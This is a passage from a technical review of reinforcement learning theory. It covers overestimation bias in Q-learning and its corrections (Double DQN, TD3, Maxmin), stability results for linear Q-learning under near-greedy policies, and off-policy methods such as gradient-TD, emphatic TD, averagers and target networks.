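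In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN, the deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a target network. DQN's target uses the target network's highest value for the next state. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. No action's value can exceed the target network's highest one, so with the same networks this target is never above DQN's. Some overestimation remains because the target network is a periodic copy of the current network, and the two are identical right after each copy.

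Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents achieved on 49 Atari video games. DQN overestimated in all 49, by varying amounts. With the same settings, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

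In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more stably. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that overestimation caused the drops, rather than the general instability of off-policy learning. Because the two algorithms differed only in their targets, the comparison is good evidence that the maximum's bias contributed in these games. It does not rule out an interaction between that bias and off-policy instability, because lowering the targets would also help if shared parameters were amplifying the bias.

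### Taking the lower of several estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Double DQN's approach hardly helped in actor-critic learning, because the policy changes so slowly that the critic and its delayed copy are nearly the same. Two separately trained critics worked better but still overestimated values, partly because they learned from the same stored data and from each other's targets.

Their alternative, clipped double Q-learning, also trains two critics. The actor proposes the next action a′, the delayed copies of both critics value it, and both critics learn from the lower value:

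r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ).

The target can never be higher than with either critic alone, but it can easily be too low. If the critics' errors are independent of each other and of a′, and uniform between −ε and ε, the lower of the two estimates is too low by ε/3 on average. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions that look bad and so does not spread their low values.

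The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often and adds a little noise to a′. Removing the clipping from TD3 lowered the average return from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant task and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, make the strength of the correction adjustable. The agent keeps N estimates of every action value. It first takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action and then the highest of these minimums over the actions:

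r + γ max_b min_i Qᵢ(s′, b).

It then updates one of the N estimates, chosen at random, towards this target. With N = 1 this is Q-learning, and a larger N lowers the target. For n equally good actions and the same uniform errors as in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis, the bias is γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of the fractions

k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1, 2, …, n.

For ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives:

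| Number of estimates N | Bias per backup | Accumulated bias if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −0.004 | −0.04 |
| 8 | −0.36 | −3.6 |

As N grows further, the bias per backup approaches −0.9. Four estimates would be almost ideal in this example, but the best N depends on the number of actions and on how close their true values are, which the designer rarely knows. The table also keeps ε fixed, but each estimate becomes noisier if the N estimates share the data. Lan and colleagues calculate that, with shared data, the minimum has a lower variance than a single estimate trained on all the data only if N is at least 8, which already gives a substantial underestimate in this example.

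On seven small benchmark games, a neural-network version matched or outperformed DQN, Double DQN and a method that averages several estimates. Lan and colleagues tuned N between 2 and 9 for each game. In the two games where they compared values of N, a larger one slowed early learning but improved final scores.

### Two networks that learn from each other

Double DQN trains only one set of action values, whereas the original double Q-learning trains two. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) introduces Deep Double Q-learning, which also trains two. Each set's update uses that set to select the next action and the other set's target network to evaluate it. The two sets learn from different random samples of a shared store of past transitions. One version uses two separate networks, and the other uses a single network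 with two output layers.

On 57 Atari games, both versions scored higher overall than Double DQN. The version with two output layers overestimated slightly less than Double DQN and had the best median score. The version with separate networks mostly underestimated, and did very badly in a few games. Making the separate networks more independent by also giving them separate stores of data reduced overestimation further, but performance collapsed in nearly all of the 11 games tested.

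In these experiments, each set of values received half as many updates as Double DQN's network. Doubling the number of updates lowered the scores in most of the games tested, although overestimation generally remained at or below Double DQN's level. In one game, BattleZone, the separate networks' estimates then diverged downwards. This can occur in the recursion because a negative b drives the error towards minus infinity if ρ exceeds 1. Nagarajan and colleagues note that they have not shown that the lower overestimation caused the better scores.

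### Harmless and useful overestimates

An overestimate is not always harmful. If every action's value in every state is too high by the same amount, the greedy policy does not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that DQN learned to play Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. But the error has to be the same for all the actions the agent compares. In roulette, Q-learning's estimates for the bets differed by only a few cents, but all of them were far above zero, the correct value of walking away, so the greedy policy kept gambling.

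Overestimates can help if they draw the agent towards good but uncertain actions. Lan and colleagues test this with a variant of Sutton and Barto's left-or-right example that has eight noisy actions on the left. When the noisy rewards had a negative mean, as in the original, double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When the mean was positive, Q-learning was fastest and double Q-learning settled on the wrong action. Whether the bias helped depended only on whether the noisy region was worth visiting. A designer can direct an exploration bonus to rarely tried actions, but the bias in Q-learning can persist even for actions tried often. Q-learning still overestimated the roulette bets after trying each of them 100,000 times.

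Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, try to use the maximum early in training and remove its bias later. They modify actor-critic methods, whose critics normally learn the value of the current policy. Let u be the target minus the current estimate. In place of the squared error u², the critic minimises

τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

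With τ = 0.5, this has the same minimum as the ordinary squared error, so the critic learns the average target. A higher τ gives more weight to targets above the estimate. If the targets are 0 and 1 with equal probability, the best estimate is τ. As τ approaches 1, the critic's estimate approaches the highest target among the actions the policy tries, without a search for the maximum. In their walking tasks, Omura and colleagues start τ at 0.8 or 0.9 and lower it steadily to 0.5.

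On ten simulated walking tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, this raised the average score of TD3 from 493 to 740 and that of SAC, another widely used actor-critic method, from 658 to 746. SAC reached 731 with τ fixed at 0.7, so much of the gain did not depend on the gradual transition. But with τ fixed at higher values, the score fell to 588 at 0.9 and 365 at 0.95. With the transition, every starting value from 0.7 to 0.95 gave a score between 720 and 746.

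Omura and colleagues also report that a higher τ increased overestimation and made the policy more random early in training, and they conclude that overestimation promotes exploration. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because τ also changes which value the critic is trained to estimate. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that adds only the bias.

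## Does training near the greedy policy restore stability?

When an agent that acts on its estimates overrates an action, it takes that action often, and the rewards that follow soon pull the estimate down. An agent that ignores its estimates when choosing actions gets much less of this correction. In Wiering's example, θ grows when the agent acts randomly but shrinks when it acts greedily.

Meyn tests the idea on a version of Baird's star in which the agent receives a reward of 10 for each step that starts at the centre and nothing for other steps. When the agent acts at random half the time and greedily otherwise, the estimates converge at γ = 0.95 but diverge at γ = 0.99. When it acts at random much less often, they are also stable at γ = 0.99.

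### A softmax that scales with the estimates

Meyn's 2023 theorem builds on this observation to give a stability guarantee for linear Q-learning. The behaviour policy takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise samples from the near-greedy softmax, whose weights are exp(κQ(s, a)/‖θ‖) once ‖θ‖ exceeds 1. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that purely random behaviour has a unique stationary distribution, and that the features are linearly independent on the state-action pairs this random behaviour visits. If ε is small enough and κ is large enough, the parameters end up, with probability 1, within a fixed bound that does not depend on where they started.

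The argument resembles the one for on-policy TD(0). Freeze θ for a moment, and let ‖Q‖² be the mean square of the current estimates over the state-action pairs that the resulting policy visits. Let M(s′) be the highest estimate at the next state and R(s, a) the expected reward. The average update changes ½‖θ‖² at a rate proportional to

E[ Q(s, a) ( r + γM(s′) − Q(s, a) ) ] ≤ ‖R‖‖Q‖ + γ‖M‖‖Q‖ − ‖Q‖².

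If the agent always acts greedily, M(s′) is the estimate of the pair it really visits next, so ‖M‖ = ‖Q‖ and the last two terms add up to −(1 − γ)‖Q‖². With a little random action, the next pair is still the greedy one with probability at least 1 − ε. This gives (1 − ε)‖M‖² ≤ ‖Q‖², and the bound becomes

‖R‖‖Q‖ − [ 1 − γ/√(1 − ε) ] ‖Q‖².

For ε below 1 − γ² the bracket is positive, so large estimates shrink. With n actions, the softmax's average value falls short of the maximum by at most ‖θ‖ log(n)/κ, which is negligible when κ is large. The random actions are still necessary because they ensure that ‖Q‖ grows in proportion to ‖θ‖. Without them, θ could drift in a direction that leaves Q unchanged at the visited pairs.

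Meyn's own proof treats the random actions more cautiously, and his theorem requires

ε < (1 − γ)² / [ (1 − γ)² + γ² ].

| γ | Limit on ε in Meyn's theorem | 1 − γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.020 |

At γ = 0.99, the theorem allows about one random action in 10,000. Both limits are sufficient but not necessary, since learning on the star converges at γ = 0.95 with ε = 0.5, far above either. However, Meyn calculates that on the star, the pull towards the solution nearly vanishes in some directions as ε approaches zero, which can make the estimates very noisy.

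Dividing by ‖θ‖ keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. With an ordinary softmax, larger parameters make the choice sharper, so a tiny change in θ can switch the agent from one action to another. The average update then changes a lot, because the matrix A, which depends on the policy, multiplies a large θ. Dividing by ‖θ‖ makes the action probabilities less sensitive to θ in the same proportion as θ grows, which cancels the effect of multiplying by a larger θ. An ε-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action except with probability ε, can still switch suddenly. For that policy, Meyn proves only that the average update is zero at some θ, provided the agent may break ties at random, and that this θ is locally stable if there are no ties.

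The theorem also implies that the projected Bellman equation for Q-learning has a solution, which was already an open question. Outside a large ball, the average update points inwards, so a small enough average step maps the ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The average update is zero there, so that point solves the equation. The projection in this equation weights each pair by how often the agent visits it, and these weights depend on θ through the policy.

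### Rates of approach to a bounded set

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, add a rate. They use essentially the same policy and also assume finitely many states and actions, a small enough ε and a large enough κ. Their condition on the chain is slightly stricter than Meyn's, since random behaviour must be able to reach every state from every other without a fixed cycle. For step sizes proportional to 1/(t + t₀), they prove that after some time

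E‖θ_t‖² ≤ B₁‖θ₀‖²/(t + t₀)^B₂ + B₃,

where the B's are positive constants. The influence of the starting point fades, but B₃ remains.

It remains because of a leftover term in the proof. For a step size α, the mean square obeys a recursion of the form

z ← (1 − aα)z + ξα.

In a typical convergence proof, the last term would be of order α² and would become negligible as the steps shrink. Here it is of order α, like the contraction, so the recursion guarantees only that z ends up near or below ξ/a, however small the steps become.

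A bounded average does not guarantee that each run stays bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) give an example in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. At step n, a quantity z shrinks by the fraction (n + 1)^(−3/4), and with probability 1/(n + 1) it also jumps up by (n + 1)^(1/4). If z starts at zero, its mean never exceeds 1, yet with probability 1 the jumps continue forever and become arbitrarily large. Linear Q-learning cannot jump like this, because one update changes θ by at most a multiple of α(‖θ‖ + 1). They use this bound to prove that individual runs also approach a bounded set, and to derive the rate. They state explicitly in this second paper that the features must be linearly independent.

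The paper's informal explanation of the instability is less convincing. It attributes the instability to policies that become too greedy as θ grows and so exploit their own errors. But in Meyn's analysis, acting greedily helps stabilise learning, and the theorem sets a minimum for κ, not a maximum. Dividing by ‖θ‖ instead prevents abrupt switching.

The first paper also includes an experiment on Baird's star with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, in which the parameters stayed bounded in ten runs of 1,500 steps. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because ε is about 1,000 times Meyn's limit and every action in the paper's version of the star leads to the centre. The agent therefore makes nearly all its updates at the one state where they stabilise the star, whatever policy it follows.

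### Random data: one solution, two or none

Mehta and Meyn examine what happens when the behaviour policy ignores the estimates. Take one parameter and features that are never negative. For positive θ the highest estimate belongs to the action with the largest feature, and for negative θ to the one with the smallest. Define

F = E[ φ(s, a)² ], H = E[ φ(s, a) max_b φ(s′, b) ], L = E[ φ(s, a) min_b φ(s′, b) ] and m = E[ rφ(s, a) ].

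The average update is then α[m − (F − γH)θ] for positive θ and α[m − (F − γL)θ] for negative θ. F is always larger than γL, so a very negative θ always rises. Whether a very positive θ falls depends on H:

- If γH < F, the projected Bellman equation has one solution, and it is stable.
- If γH > F and m is negative, there are two solutions. The lower one is stable, but θ grows without limit if it starts above the upper one.
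- If γH > F and m is positive, there is no solution, and θ grows without limit from any starting point.

(Mehta and Meyn's proposition has the signs backwards in the last two cases, as their formula for the average update shows.) Divergence here is always towards higher estimates, consistent with the convexity argument for a single parameter.

A single state with two actions is enough to produce all three cases. Both actions lead back to the state and earn the same reward, and their features are 1 and 2. If the agent picks them equally often, F = 2.5 and H = 3, so the behaviour changes at γ = 5/6. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1, the only solution is θ = 15, which gives action values of 15 and 30, although the true value of both is 5. The table compares random and greedy data for γ = 0.9, where the true value of both actions is 10 for a reward of 1 and −10 for a reward of −1.

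| Reward | Data | Solutions for θ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | None | θ grows without limit |
| −1 | Random | −1.3 and 7.5 | Converges to −1.3 from below 7.5, diverges from above |
| 1 | Greedy | 5 | Converges; values 5 and 10 |
| −1 | Greedy | −10 | Converges; values −10 and −20 |

With greedy data, the agent's preferred action gets its correct value, and only the other action's value is wrong. The agent can also explore without losing stability. If it acts at random with probability ε, θ stays bounded for ε up to 0.67 at γ = 0.9, and up to 0.078 at γ = 0.99.

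Mehta and Meyn illustrate the same three cases with a real-valued state that halves and receives random noise at each step, whatever the agent does. In all three cases, a softmax policy with κ = 5 makes the average update push large parameters back. For finite problems that meet the conditions of the 2023 theorem, they also prove that a single parameter converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions.

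### Two stable solutions with ideal features

With two parameters, near-greedy training can settle on a bad solution even when a perfect one exists. Mehta and Meyn construct a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. One feature is the optimal value function Q∗, so θ = (1, 0) represents it exactly. The other feature is the optimal value function for a different set of rewards, which match the real rewards for action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1 but differ elsewhere.

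| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is 0 | Value at θ = (1, 0) | Value at θ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.33 | 0.22 | −4.94 | −6.56 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.03 | 0.61 | −2.92 | −8.57 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.34 | 0.84 | −4.41 | −5.41 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.24 | 0.31 | −1.92 | −3.68 |

(The paper prints the equivalent of −3.56 in place of −6.56, a misprint that the Bellman equation exposes.)

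Suppose θ = (0, 1). The greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The estimates for these two state-action pairs, −6.56 and −3.68, equal the policy's returns, so the average temporal-difference error is zero and θ does not change. But the estimate for action 1 in state 0 is too low. It is −8.57, while taking that action once and then following the same policy would give −5.10, which is better than the −6.56 from action 0. The best policy takes action 1 in every state and gets −2.92 from state 0.

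Both solutions are stable because neither has ties between actions, so a small change in θ leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Near each solution, Q-learning therefore behaves like on-policy TD(0) for a fixed policy, which pulls θ back. A little randomness has little effect. With κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, the bad solution moves only to (0.0076, 0.9942). This ε is well below Meyn's limit of 0.1 for γ = 0.75, so θ stays bounded, but boundedness does not help the agent leave the bad solution.

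Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each, starting from θ = (0.5, 0.6), chosen so that about half the runs would end near each of two stable solutions. There must also be a third, unstable solution, although they count only two in all. In two dimensions, a continuous average update that points inwards at large θ cannot have two stable solutions and no others. With the model's numbers, the unstable solution lies close to their starting point, which explains why chance determined where each run went.

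Completely random data work better in this example. With ε = 1, only (1, 0) remains, and the average updates lead there from every starting point. Mehta and Meyn say that no available theory explains this success. Random behaviour probably helps because it keeps trying action 1 in state 0, so the false estimate of −8.57 cannot persist. Optimistic values, in the older sense of estimates deliberately kept high, are also meant to prevent this kind of error. Near-greedy training lets such errors persist because it collects little data on an action whose value is underestimated.

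### Why greedy improvement can go in circles

The same lack of data can also prevent learning from settling. In Gordon's 1996 example, SARSA with an ε-greedy policy switches between policies forever. De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration, which repeatedly backs up the values and fits the approximator to the result, can oscillate in the same way and may have no fixed point. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), Young and Sutton attribute such failures to the agent fitting its values to the states its current policy visits, but improving the policy by comparing them with the values of states it rarely or never visits.

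The examples need only one decision. From the start, going left leads to state B and then D, while going right leads to C and then E. Rewards are not discounted. Going right is always better, with a return of 2 rather than 0. The approximator assigns one shared value to B and E and another to C and D. The agent evaluates its current policy exactly, then switches to whichever of B and C has the higher estimate. Only the timing of the rewards differs between the three cases.

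| True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates for ever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its first policy |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the last case, the agent ends up with the worse policy even if it starts with the better one. All of this can happen without bootstrapping, noise or an error in any state the current policy visits. Young and Sutton also prove that approximate value iteration, which does bootstrap, has the same fixed points in these examples. The bad solution in Mehta and Meyn's problem likewise has wrong values where its policy would have to go to improve, although its values are correct everywhere the policy does go.

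A smoother policy can make the alternating case converge. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the fitted values are 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. A softmax policy has a fixed point at ρ = 1/2, where the two values are equal, but the agent's expected return there is 1 instead of 2. If the agent fully re-evaluates its policy each time and chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(κ × value), it converges to this point only when κ is below 2, and alternates again when κ is larger.

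*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reports similar behaviour in Gordon's example, with ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01. The estimates oscillated when the softmax was sharp. The oscillation stopped when the rewards were a tenth as large, which shrinks the differences between action values and makes the softmax less sharp. With rewards four times as large, the estimates oscillated but did not diverge. Shrinking the step sizes slows the oscillation but does not stop it.

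It is easier to combine a smooth policy with bounded parameters in SARSA than in Q-learning. SARSA's target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the maximum, and Meyn proves that the parameters then stay bounded for any positive κ and any ε between 0 and 1. The designer can therefore make the policy as smooth as the SARSA convergence theorem of Melo and colleagues requires. For Q-learning, which uses the maximum, Meyn's theorem needs a large κ, which makes the policy change quickly wherever two actions have similar estimates.

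### What a bound on the parameters guarantees

The inequality behind Meyn's theorem gives an idea of how large the estimates can be. Apart from the small effect of the softmax, ‖θ‖ shrinks on average whenever ‖Q‖ exceeds

‖R‖ / [ 1 − γ/√(1 − ε) ].

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this level is at most 10.5, just above the highest possible return of 10. But ‖Q‖ is an average over visits, so a bound on it, like the error bound for TD(0), hardly limits the estimates of rarely visited pairs. A bound on θ therefore rules out divergence but still allows soft divergence, and a rarely visited action with a huge estimate can make the greedy policy choose wrongly.

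The bound also does not show which solution the agent reaches. Mehta and Meyn recommend running the algorithm several times, measuring the return of each resulting policy and keeping the best. If half the runs succeed, as they did from the starting point Mehta and Meyn chose, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about 1 in 1,000. The method works only when it is practical to test the policies and some runs find a good one.

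An efficient method probably can't guarantee finding the best policy in every case. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kane and colleagues that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when a weighted sum of the features can represent Q∗ exactly. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, so an efficient method with such a guarantee would need further assumptions about the environment or the features.

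## Modified algorithms that provably stay stable

Near-greedy training changes the data but keeps the update rule. Other methods change the rule so that it stays stable on data from almost any policy. Several of these methods are provably stable, but each has a drawback. The two-state example with values θ and 2θ shows most of these drawbacks. Unless stated otherwise, γ is 0.9, the rewards are zero and the designer samples both states equally, so the average TD(0) update multiplies θ by 1 + 0.2α, and θ diverges.

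### Descending a fixed error

TD(0) ignores the effect of θ on its own target. The residual-gradient method, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1995, puts the missing term back:

θ ← θ + αδ [ φ(s) − γφ(s′) ]

When transitions are deterministic, the residual-gradient update is gradient descent on the average of δ², the mean squared Bellman error. In the two-state example, an update in state 1 changes θ by −0.64αθ and an update in state 2 changes it by −0.04αθ. With small steps, both updates move θ towards zero, so θ cannot diverge under any sampling distribution.

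Random transitions cause a difficulty. The error worth minimising is the square of the expected δ in each state, but

E[ δ² | s ] = (E[ δ | s ])² + the variance of the target.

If the same next state is used in both δ and φ(s′), the residual-gradient method also reduces the variance of δ, and it can do this by making the values of possible next states more alike. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the values of B and C are 1 and 0, but the method settles on 0.75 and 0.25, even when a table stores a separate value for each state. Drawing two independent next states from s, one for δ and one for φ(s′), fixes this. A simulator can supply both, but an agent following a single trajectory usually cannot obtain the second.

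Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, add that the residual-gradient method often learns slowly in practice. One reason is visible in state 2, where TD(0) shrinks θ by 4α(1 − γ)θ per update, while the residual-gradient method shrinks it by 4α(1 − γ)²θ, which is 100 times less at γ = 0.99.

Minimising the Bellman error also gives a different solution from TD. In Scherrer's version of the example, with γ = 0.83 and a reward of 1 in state 1, the true values are 1 and 0. TD's solution is θ = 50, which gives values of 50 and 100. Minimising the Bellman error gives θ = −1.2 and values of −1.2 and −2.4, which are wrongly negative but far closer to the true values. This reflects a general guarantee that if no state's expected Bellman error exceeds e, no value is wrong by more than e/(1 − γ).

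### A second set of weights

Gradient-TD methods descend a different error, the distance between V_θ and its projected backup ΠT^πV_θ. With C = E[ φφᵀ ], the square of this distance is

(b − Aθ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aθ),

and the downhill direction is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ). This is a product of several averages, which a single transition cannot estimate without bias. The method therefore learns part of the product separately. A second list of weights u predicts the temporal-difference error from the features:

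u ← u + α′ [ δ − φ(s)·u ] φ(s)

θ ← θ + α [ φ(s) − γφ(s′) ] (φ(s)·u)

Once u has settled at C⁻¹(b − Aθ), the average change in θ is α times the downhill direction. Because u summarises many past transitions, the agent doesn't need to sample a second next state.

In the two-state example, A is −0.2 and C is 2.5, so the average change in θ is −α(A²/C)θ, or −0.016αθ. Squaring A removes the negative sign that makes TD(0) diverge, but it also makes a small A much smaller. In Scherrer's version at γ = 0.83, A is 0.01, and each update on average moves θ towards the solution by only 0.00004α times the remaining distance. The solution is still θ = 50, because the method solves the same projected Bellman equation as TD.

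Sutton and colleagues describe gradient-TD methods as perhaps the most successful approach to off-policy learning up to 2015. They converge for suitable step sizes, and their computing time per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Least-squares TD, which estimates A and b and solves for θ directly, needs time and memory proportional to the square of that number. However, gradient-TD methods require the designer to tune the second step size, α′, for each problem.

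Greedy-GQ extends the idea to Q-learning. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) points out that the maximum makes the error non-convex, so Greedy-GQ is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, which may be far from Q∗. In the example of a single state with two actions and features 1 and 2, ordinary Q-learning diverges with random data and a reward of 1. Greedy-GQ instead stops at θ = 0, where the error is smallest, and values both actions at 0 although they are worth 10. With a reward of −1, Greedy-GQ converges from any positive starting point to θ = 7.5, the solution that Q-learning moves away from. It then values the actions at 7.5 and 15, although both are worth −10.

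### Reweighting the updates

Off-policy TD(0) can fail because one step under the evaluated policy may put more weight on states with large values. Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, changes the weights so that this cannot happen. It multiplies each TD(0) update by the importance-sampling ratio ρ, as off-policy TD usually does, and also by a number F that the agent computes as it goes along:

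F ← 1 + γ · (ρ of the previous action) · F

A state whose value is used as a target for other states should itself be updated enough, so each update passes its weight, multiplied by γρ, on to the next state.

Let q(s) be the share of time the behaviour policy spends in s, and let f(s) be the average weight that s receives. If p(s, s′) is the probability that the evaluated policy moves from s to s′, then

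f(s′) = q(s′) + γ Σ f(s) p(s, s′),

with the sum over s. After one step under the evaluated policy and a discount of γ, the weight on each state is thus f − q, which is always less than f. Since v(s)v(s′) is at most the average of v(s)² and v(s′)²,

xᵀAx ≥ ½ Σ [ (1 − γ)f(s) + q(s) ] v(s)².

The right-hand side is positive for every nonzero x if the features are independent. This restores the property that makes on-policy TD(0) stable. (Sutton and colleagues prove it by checking the row and column sums of a matrix, which are the two terms in the bracket.)

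They apply the method to a version of the two-state example in which the agent moves left or right at random and evaluates the policy of always going right. State 1 has a weight of 0.5, and state 2 has a weight of 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9.5. State 1 now has 5% of the total weight, well below the 33% at which θ starts to diverge, and A rises from −0.2 to 3.4.

The drawback is high variance. In this example ρ is 2 when the agent goes right and 0 when it goes left, so each step to the right multiplies F by 1.8 and adds 1. A run of 20 steps to the right has a probability of about one in a million, but it raises F above 280,000. Sutton and colleagues calculate the mean and variance of the weight passed on from a single starting state. After t steps the mean is 0.9^t and the variance is 1.62^t − 0.81^t. After 50 steps the mean is about 0.005 and the variance about 30 billion.

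They ran the example 50 times from θ = 1 with a constant step size of 0.001. Off-policy TD(0) diverged in every run. Emphatic TD approached zero quickly in most runs, but in a few θ jumped far from zero before returning. In a variant where the evaluated policy ends the episode after state 2, F stays bounded and emphatic TD converged reliably. The designer can also cap F, but this introduces some bias. Huizhen Yu proved that emphatic TD converges with probability 1 when the step sizes shrink suitably, but that proof, like the stability theorem, applies to evaluating a fixed policy and not to Q-learning.

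### Approximators that can only average

Another approach restricts the approximator. Both backups contract in the maximum norm, but the values can diverge if fitting the result increases the largest error. In 1995 Geoffrey Gordon proposed using only averagers, which are approximators whose fitted values are weighted averages of the targets, with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. Grouping states is the simplest example. Averaging two sets of targets with the same weights cannot increase the largest difference between them, so a backup followed by fitting still multiplies the largest error by at most γ, with or without the maximum over actions.

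Wiering describes an averaging form of Q-learning that moves each parameter towards the target itself:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α [ target − θᵢ ] φᵢ(s)

The standard rule would subtract the whole estimate φ(s)·θ instead of θᵢ. Rescaling the features to 0.5 and 1 lets us apply the averaging rule to the two-state example. Both targets are then 0.9θ, so their average is too. A full averaging fit therefore shrinks θ by 10%, whereas least squares would enlarge it by 8%.

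Averaging can also give the wrong answer to an easy problem. In Wiering's two-point case, the features are 0.5 and 1 and the targets are 1 and 2. The parameter θ = 2 fits both exactly, and least squares finds it. The averaging rule weights each target by its feature and settles on

(0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (0.5 + 1) = 5/3,

which gives the values 0.83 and 1.67. Each parameter moves towards the full target and takes no account of what the feature multiplies it by. In maze experiments with 51 × 51 cells, Wiering found that averaging worked better for small discount factors. For large ones the standard method gave better results, though it did not always converge.

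Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, extends averagers to infinitely many parameters. The parameters form a continuous function over some space, such as the set of neurons in the last hidden layer of a trained network. Wang's method works with two averaging operations. One computes each action value as a weighted average of the parameters, with weights that sum to at most 1. The other computes each new parameter as a weighted average of the backed-up action values, based on how often the behaviour policy visits them. The whole cycle contracts by γ and has a unique fixed point. The largest error there is at most

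(largest change to Q∗ from averaging it into parameters and back) / (1 − γ).

If this averaging changes Q∗ by up to 0.5, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 50, which is half the largest possible return for rewards between 0 and 1.

Wang's algorithms learn from a single trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy, and after n steps their random error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of parameters hardly matters if many of them have nearly the same effect. With a frozen network, how hard learning is depends on how many distinct response patterns the neurons have, so learning with a very wide network can be as easy as with a narrow one.

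Keeping the contraction also controls noisy updates. In *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, Chen and Maguluri (2026) show that if the average update contracts in any norm, the mean squared error of the noisy version has an explicit bound. With a small constant step size α, the influence of the starting point fades geometrically and an error proportional to α remains. The usual proof fails for the maximum norm because that norm has corners, so Chen and Maguluri replace it with a smooth approximation.

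### Freezing the target

The remaining methods let the designer keep ordinary linear features. Their common ingredient is a target network, whose parameters θ̂ supply the targets while θ learns:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max_b φ(s′, b)·θ̂ − φ(s, a)·θ ] φ(s, a)

While θ̂ stays fixed, training θ is ordinary regression towards fixed targets, and it converges under any sampling distribution that covers the features. This result doesn't cover what happens when the agent copies θ into θ̂ and starts again.

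In the two-state example, solving each frozen problem exactly repeats the divergent least-squares iteration from 1996, so each copy multiplies the parameter by 6γ/5, or 1.08. The parameter still grows if each regression is stopped early, because θ moves part of the way from θ̂ to 1.08θ̂.

Freezing the target slows the growth of θ. With α = 0.01, a thousand average updates multiply θ by about 7.4 under ordinary TD(0), but by only 1.08 if the target stays frozen throughout.

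Chen and colleagues find the same factor of 6γ/5 in a Q-learning problem with two states, two actions and positive rewards. In their simulations, Q-learning diverged both with and without a target network. But on Baird's star, where full fits contract, the target network was enough to prevent divergence.

Freezing the target parameters can even cause divergence. In Lee and Lim's example with features 1 and −10, each exact fit multiplies θ by −4.03, although ordinary Q-learning with small steps converges. Many programs instead move the frozen copy θ̂ gradually, with θ̂ ← θ̂ + β(θ − θ̂). If an exact fit multiplies the parameter by m, this update multiplies θ̂ by 1 + β(m − 1). Any positive β below about 0.4 therefore restores convergence when m = −4.03, but no positive β does when m = 1.08.

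### Penalising large parameters

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combine a gradually moving target network with ridge regularisation, which subtracts αηθ at each update and so pulls the parameters towards zero. In the two-state example, the solution of the frozen problem becomes

θ = [ 3γ / (2.5 + η) ] θ̂.

With γ = 0.9, the factor falls below 1 when η exceeds 0.2.

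The algorithm also projects θ and θ̂ back onto large balls around the origin whenever they leave those balls. This mainly helps the proof by guaranteeing that the target moves slowly compared with θ. If η is large enough relative to the features, θ converges with probability 1 to a solution of a regularised projected Bellman equation, and that solution is the only one inside the ball. Unlike Meyn's theorem, this result does not require near-greedy data. The behaviour policy may change with θ̂, as long as it changes smoothly and keeps exploring everything.

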